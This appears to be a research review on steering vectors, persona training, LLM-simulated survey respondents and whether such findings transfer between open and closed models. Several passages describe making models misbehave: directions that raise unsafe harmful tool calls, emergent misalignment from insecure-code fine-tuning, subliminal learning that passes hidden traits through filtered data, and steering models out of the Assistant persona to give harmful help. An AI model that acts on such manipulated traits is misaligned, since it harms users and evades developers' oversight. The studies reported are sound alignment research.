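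Training can also make a group look too uniform. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) used DPO to train a 70-billion-parameter open model on the World Values Survey. The trained model predicted 57.9% of individual answers exactly, compared with 52.8% for GPT-4o and 52.6% for always choosing the most common answer. But its answers had only half the spread of the human answers, and for Nigeria only 11%. The base model it descended from, which had no chat training, came slightly closer to the human distributions. Developers of closed models rarely offer base versions, which is another reason to simulate groups with an open model.

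### When a stronger base model matters more

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, compared 16 prompted models by how many random survey respondents each could replace:

worth = variance of one respondent's answer ÷ model's mean squared error

If a population splits 60 to 40 on a question, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A model with a mean squared error of 0.02 is then worth 0.48 / 0.02 = 24 respondents. Across 961 questions from older surveys, open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters were worth 6 to 8 respondents, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was worth 21 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 23. None of the open models had special training on survey answers, so the result shows how much a stronger base model helps when the user has no relevant data.

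Real survey results can also improve a prompted model. On a set of new weekly polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents by itself and about 50 when its prompt included the results for half of the survey's other questions. For subgroups, such as supporters of one party, including the overall result raised the figure from 27 to 163. A polling firm with a few fresh results can therefore add them to the prompt of the strongest model available, without training anything.

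An open model is the better candidate when the user has many records of similar people doing the same task, as with the Amazon sessions or the other conditions of an experiment, because training can teach it patterns too numerous to fit in a prompt. None of these studies compared a trained open model with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 on the same questions, so the size of any remaining advantage is unknown. Training a closed model would combine the two approaches. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) did this with GPT-4.1 and 85 real respondents, but OpenAI is closing the training service it used.

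In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) expect larger models to improve most simulations of opinions and behaviour, but to bring no improvement on about a third of the behavioural tasks they tested. They fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on five of the tasks where scale helped least, and on four of them the larger models still did no better than the smaller ones. They also found that general ability predicted accuracy poorly for Pakistan and Myanmar, which appear less often in the training text. In Bang and colleagues' tests on surveys covering mainly Africa, Latin America and other less represented populations, even the best model was only as accurate as a sample of 13 to 17 respondents, so a few dozen real interviews would be more accurate for these groups than the strongest prompted model.

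## Do findings carry over from one model to another, and from open to closed

Most of the evidence on steering and character training comes from a few families of open models. A developer working with another model might want to reuse an artefact, such as a steering vector or an adapter, reuse a recipe, such as difference-in-means, or rely on a conclusion, such as the finding that prompted personas fade. One of these can carry over when another doesn't. A vector can be useless in a new model even though the recipe that produced it works there, and the recipe can work while the results contradict the original conclusion.

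### Moving a vector to a later version of the same model

A vector should transfer most easily between two versions of one model, because their activations have the same length and the later version was trained from the earlier one's weights. Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed vectors for four traits at 17 points in OLMo-3's pretraining and found usable persona vectors after only 0.22% of the run. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but this is far above chance, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to zero. These early vectors could still steer the finished chat model.

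The traits appeared at different times. The evil vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely become steerable by the end of pretraining. Post-training then weakened some of the vectors. For evil and sycophancy, most of the weakening came from preference training with DPO.

The results were broadly similar in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model trained on different data. The one exception was evil vectors extracted before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining, which had almost no effect on the finished chat model. Vectors from earlier in a model's training therefore often work on the finished model, but not always.

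A steering vector may also work less well after a model is trained to reason. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar compared chat models with models of the same architecture that had been trained to reason step by step. A vector that controlled cognitive biases, such as neglect of base rates, in a chat model did not transfer cleanly to its reasoning counterpart. The study tested biases rather than personas, and a different steering strength might have worked better, but the result suggests that a shared architecture may not be enough for a vector to transfer.

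### Mapping a vector into a different model

Activations in two unrelated models may have different lengths, and the third number in one has no particular connection with the third number in the other. A vector therefore has to be translated first. The usual method runs the same prompts through both models, records their activations, and fits a linear map:

target activation ≈ W × source activation + b

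Ridge regression chooses the matrix W and the offset b that make the errors small, with a penalty that keeps the entries of W from growing large. The prompts need no labels. Suppose the source model has two numbers per activation, the target has three, and three prompts give these invented values:

| Prompt | Source model | Target model |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| B | (1, 0) | (3, 1, 2) |
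| C | (0, 1) | (1, 2, 0) |

Increasing the first source number by 1 adds (2, 0, 1) to the target activation, and increasing the second by 1 adds (0, 1, −1). If the source model's warmth vector is (1, −1), the mapped vector is (2, 0, 1) − (0, 1, −1) = (2, −1, 2). The offset b cancels because a steering vector is a difference between two activations.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested such maps on all 110 ordered pairs of 11 chat models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Their main example was a refusal vector, the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless instructions. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests. They compared the mapped vector's effect with that of the target's own vector:

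recovery = (effect of mapped vector − no steering) / (effect of own vector − no steering)

If a model refuses no harmless requests by default, 80% of them with its own vector, and 60% with the mapped vector, recovery is 75% (60/80). They also mapped a direction used to score which of several answers is correct, and measured how much of the accuracy gain on TruthfulQA remained after mapping.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Recovery, refusal | Recovery, TruthfulQA |
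|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions plus unlabelled prompts like those behind the vector | 102% | 98% |
| Mathematics word problems only | 2% | 15% |
| None (random direction) | 1% | −6% |

For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to raise recovery to 102%. Model size made little difference, and a vector from the 1-billion-parameter Llama steered the 70-billion-parameter one with 101% recovery.

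The three-prompt example shows why the choice of prompts matters. Without prompt C, the second source number never changes, so its effect can't be estimated from the data and ridge regression sets that effect to zero. The warmth vector (1, −1) would then map to (2, 0, 1), which is only partly right. The remaining prompts cover only the (1, 0) part of the vector, which is 71% as long as the whole. Armstrong and colleagues compute a coverage score this way, and across more than 16,000 runs it tracked how well the mapped tool worked. Someone mapping a warmth vector could therefore check the score first and, if it was low, add warm and cold conversations to the prompts.

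The experiment did not test a persona trait, and refusal may be an unusually easy case, since developers train nearly all chat models to refuse similar requests. Transferring a refusal vector also has little practical value, because anyone with access to the target model's activations can compute one there from the same prompts. The experiment does show that models from different companies represent refusal in corresponding ways.

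The evidence for personality-like traits is more limited. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, moved vectors for sycophancy and six other behaviours into Llama 3 8B from related 1B and 3B models. They fitted a map between the models using the vectors that turn each model's last activation into token scores, which required no prompts. But their method compares models that share a tokenizer, and they measured sycophancy as a choice between two given answers instead of in free text.

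Armstrong and colleagues report that a 2026 study by Agarwal tested a range of concepts and found that steering transferred across architectures for most of them in models above about 1.7 billion parameters, but worked less well in smaller ones. They saw no such decline in their own two smallest models, which recovered 97% and 102% once the map had suitable prompts.

Some vectors almost always fail when mapped from one model to another. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that small and large models learn highly similar representations. But when they used vectors to control the language of Gemma 2 2B's replies, the model's own vector for Bulgarian and English succeeded 31% of the time, and one mapped from Gemma 2 9B succeeded 1% of the time. Vectors for languages that are common in training text transferred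 better.

### When a random vector does as well

A mapped vector can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to what its direction represents. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code and computed a misalignment direction in each. Syed then counted how many of 115 replies to non-coding questions contained unwanted code. Subtracting a model's own direction removed the code from between 21 and 51 replies. Directions mapped from other models removed it from as many as 46, but random directions did about as well in that test. Within a single model, random directions had mostly changed almost nothing.

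The maps may have been poor, since Syed fitted each one on only 115 prompts. But the comparison shows that a change in the expected direction isn't enough to establish transfer. Syed points out that an earlier study moved sycophancy vectors between Llama and Qwen without random controls, so its result is hard to interpret.

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) ran more controls on larger models. Their direction makes a model more willing to carry out harmful requests through software tools, such as filtering job applicants by neighbourhood. They fitted maps on harmless inputs only and used them to carry the direction from a small model to a larger related model. The table shows how many percentage points each direction added to the rate of unsafe tool calls.

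| Larger model | Direction mapped from the smaller model | Larger model's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +76.0 | +0.9 |
| Ministral 3 14B | +3.6 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +27.5 | +76.8 |

The strength was chosen separately for each direction, which may account for some of the differences. Random directions changed the rate by less than 2 points, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effects on Qwen and Llama. However, a direction computed after shuffling the labels on the training examples added 46.5 points in Llama, more than the mapped direction did. The success of a mapped direction therefore doesn't prove that it represents what its name suggests.

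### Subliminal learning

A trait can also pass from one model to another through training data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) prompted a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and then had it write only continuations of number sequences, such as "845, 778, 982". A student model trained on those numbers sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too, and might answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal.

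Researchers have found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. The traits passed when teacher and student shared a base model, and a short calculation suggests why that matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by δ. For a given prompt, let g be the rate at which the output changes with each weight. Then, for small changes,

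difference in the teacher's output = g · δ

student's training step ∝ (g · δ) g

The dot product of the student's step with δ is proportional to (g · δ)², which is never negative. So learning to match the teacher on any prompt, even one about numbers, moves the student's weights partly toward the teacher's or, at worst, at right angles to that direction.

Suppose a model has two weights, δ is (1, 1), and g for the number sequences is (2, 1). The teacher's output then differs by 3, and a student with a step size of 0.1 changes its weights by 0.1 × 3 × (2, 1) = (0.6, 0.3). If the model's tendency to praise cats depends equally on both weights, it rises by 2 in the teacher and by 0.9 in the student. In a model from another base, the first weight might affect only numbers and the second only cats. Training on the same number sequences would then leave that model's tendency to praise cats unchanged.

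This argument applies exactly to a fine-tuned teacher, but only for small steps. A teacher that gets its trait from a prompt has the same weights as the student, so the argument also depends on there being a small weight change that would imitate the prompt. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect more narrowly to training with LoRA adapters. The paper's experiments concentrate on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains models.

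The practical risk for persona work is that distillation could pass on an unwanted trait. A developer might use one fine-tuned copy of a model to write training data for another and remove every sentence that shows the trait. If the two share a base model, the second could still pick up the trait.

### The same recipe, with new settings

Recomputing a vector in each new model avoids the need for a map. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) tried one recipe for switching a model's replies between English and Chinese on models of 8 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Granite families. In all four, at least one combination of layer and strength gave complete control in each direction. But the best layers differed between models and between the two directions, so the settings had to be searched for again in each model.

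A search for a steering direction does not always succeed. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied which tasks a model prefers. They offered Gemma 3 27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000, recorded which one the model carried out, and used the choices to give each task a utility score. They then trained a linear probe to predict the score from a weighted sum of the model's activations as it read the task. The probe's weights form a direction that can be used for steering.

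The probe predicted the scores of new tasks well in both models, with a correlation of 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. In Gemma, it also applied to characters other than the Assistant. An evil character's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's, so assuming that the two liked the same tasks would not predict them. The Assistant's probe, applied to activations recorded while Gemma played the evil character, predicted that character's preferences with a correlation of 0.24. This correlation is weak, but it suggests that Gemma uses some of the same internal representations for both characters' preferences, even though those preferences are very different.

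To steer a choice between two tasks, Gilg and colleagues added the direction to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from those for the other. Across six prompted personas in Gemma, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character, this moved the chance of choosing the favoured task from about 5% to about 95%. The change was similar for every persona, ranging from 81 to 96 percentage points. Random directions had no effect when the researchers tested them on the default Assistant.

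In Qwen, the largest swing at comparable strengths was 0.06, although the probe predicted preferences better there than in Gemma. Raising the strength fortyfold at the most promising layer gave swings between 0.05 and 0.17, with no clear trend. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks and six layers, so its exact figures mean little. But a swing as large as Gemma's would still have been obvious.

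Qwen-3.5-122B differs from Gemma in architecture as well as size. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Gilg and colleagues note that steering along a single direction is known to have weaker effects in such models. Steering methods that take the routing into account have worked on similar designs, so the failure may come from the architecture rather than the scale.

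The conclusion about shared machinery did not carry over cleanly either. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to take on a sadistic character and tested the default Assistant's probe on it. The probe's correlation with the sadist's preferences was −0.10, while probes usually reached 0.4 to 0.7 between prompted personas in Gemma. On Llama 3.1 8B, though, a probe did transfer to personas from Open Character Training. The Qwen experiment changed the model, the training method and the character at once, so it is unclear which change made the transfer fail.

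### The Assistant in 31 languages

A vector may not even carry over from one language to another within the same model. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, recomputed Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis in Qwen3-32B for 31 languages, using translated roles and questions. The axes from two separate English runs had a cosine similarity of 0.969, so sampling alone causes little variation. The other languages' axes had an average similarity of 0.743 to the English axis, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. The axes from two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886, so noise doesn't explain most of Swahili's difference from English.

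Similarity to English rose with a language's share of the web pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive that the researchers used as a proxy for the amount of training text. Chinese was an exception. The Chinese axis had a similarity of only 0.62 to the English one, even though Chinese is common in the archive and Qwen's developer is Chinese. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese Assistant may include an element of rule-following that the English one lacks, but they could not examine the training data to check.

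These differences matter for activation capping, which raises the activation along an axis when it falls below a set threshold. When Yoo and colleagues used the English axis and threshold, the ordinary Assistant's average activation fell below the threshold in all 30 other languages. A company that calibrated capping in English would therefore alter many normal replies in Swahili or Spanish, with the largest changes in the languages with the least training text.

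The effect on steering was much smaller. Yoo and colleagues tested nine languages with prompts that ask the model to play a harmful character. Steering away from the Assistant along a language's own axis produced harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis. Two directions can therefore be separated by a large angle and still produce similar behaviour, so cosine similarity is a poor substitute for testing replies. A language model produced all the translations and nobody checked them, so translation may account for some of the difference between axes.

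Bonás and colleagues also found that transfer between languages depends on the model. When they computed their direction for unsafe tool use in one language and applied it in another, it kept its full effect in Qwen3.5-9B but about half in Llama 3.1 8B.

### What outsiders can check on a closed model

The largest gap in this research is between open models, whose activations anyone can inspect, and closed models such as Claude and GPT. Outsiders can test a question on a closed model only if they have the access that question requires.

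| Question about a closed model | What the test requires | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Does a prompted persona fade over a long conversation? | Text | Anyone |
| Does training on narrow bad examples change the wider character? | Hosted fine-tuning | Customers, if the provider sells it for that model |
| Does the Assistant's position drift during a conversation? | Reading activations | The developer |
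| Does a persona vector work, and at which layers? | Changing activations | The developer |
| Does half the strength of an adapter give half the trait? | Control of the adapter | The developer |
| Did a trait's direction exist before post-training? | The base model and early checkpoints | The developer |

A developer could let outsiders run the last four tests by giving them deeper access, but no ordinary customer has it.

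Outsiders used OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service to discover emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and subliminal learning in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are closed models. Researchers later found both behaviours in open models, where they could begin to look for the causes. As OpenAI closes the service, outsiders will lose the ability to repeat such experiments on its newer models.

Researchers can test some predictions from activation studies using only a model's text output. For instance, if Claude's Assistant also differs between languages, users should find it easier to draw Claude out of character in Swahili than in Spanish. But this result would not establish the cause, because a model with less safety training in Swahili might behave the same way even if its Assistant had the same internal direction in every language.

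Developers have published a few internal experiments on their own closed models. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o and used it to make the model more or less misaligned. According to Gilg and colleagues, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling particular emotions, computed 171 emotion directions by difference-in-means, and showed that these directions affect what the model writes. Marks and colleagues' coin-flip experiment also required inside access, because it compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a base model that outsiders cannot use.

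The first two studies confirm that large commercial models contain directions for character-like concepts and that changing activations along them changes behaviour. The Anthropic study also shows that the standard method for making steering vectors works in a model far more capable than the 7-billion-parameter models most people use it on. However, an emotion in a story is not a lasting trait, and neither study compared steering with a good persona prompt or measured how long a steered character lasts. No one outside the two companies can repeat the studies. Developers can also leave failed experiments unpublished, so two successes are weak evidence of how often steering works in closed models.

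### How far small open models are a guide

Most of the persona experiments used models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, and several studies of mapped vectors used models of 1 to 3 billion. Developers of the leading closed models do not publish model sizes, but these models are clearly more capable. In Bang and colleagues' survey tests, for instance, the best closed models could replace roughly three times as many human respondents as small open ones. Even the published internal studies of closed models cover older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

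Small models are probably still a fair guide. Refusal vectors transferred between models from five families and across a seventyfold range of sizes. Persona vectors formed early in both OLMo-3 and Apertus. The spread of bad advice followed much the same probit line in five open models, and character training made three models' rankings of traits converge. Developers train all these models on similar human writing, and a model has to represent cruelty or flattery to predict text that contains it. Closed models learn from similar writing too, so they probably develop similar directions, as the studies of GPT-4o and Claude suggest.

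Sceptics can answer that the largest differences between models arise after pretraining. Closed models go through far more post-training, much of it undisclosed, and OLMo's evil and sycophancy vectors lost some of their strength during post-training. Many current models also reason at length before they answer, and Liu and Sreedhar's results suggest that learning to do so can disrupt a direction. Architecture matters too, if it explains why steering failed in the larger Qwen model.

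Results from small models can also be falsely reassuring. A researcher who had tested only the smaller models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study might have concluded that training on insecure code was safe.

Some findings are more likely to carry over between models than others. There is good evidence that most chat models will have a direction for a common trait. There is much less reason to expect the best layer, the safe strength, the capping threshold, or the ranking of prompting, steering and training to be the same, because these have already varied among open models of similar size. Having a direction also doesn't guarantee that steering along it will change the model's behavior. In Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe predicted the model's preferences almost perfectly, but steering along the same direction hardly changed its choices.
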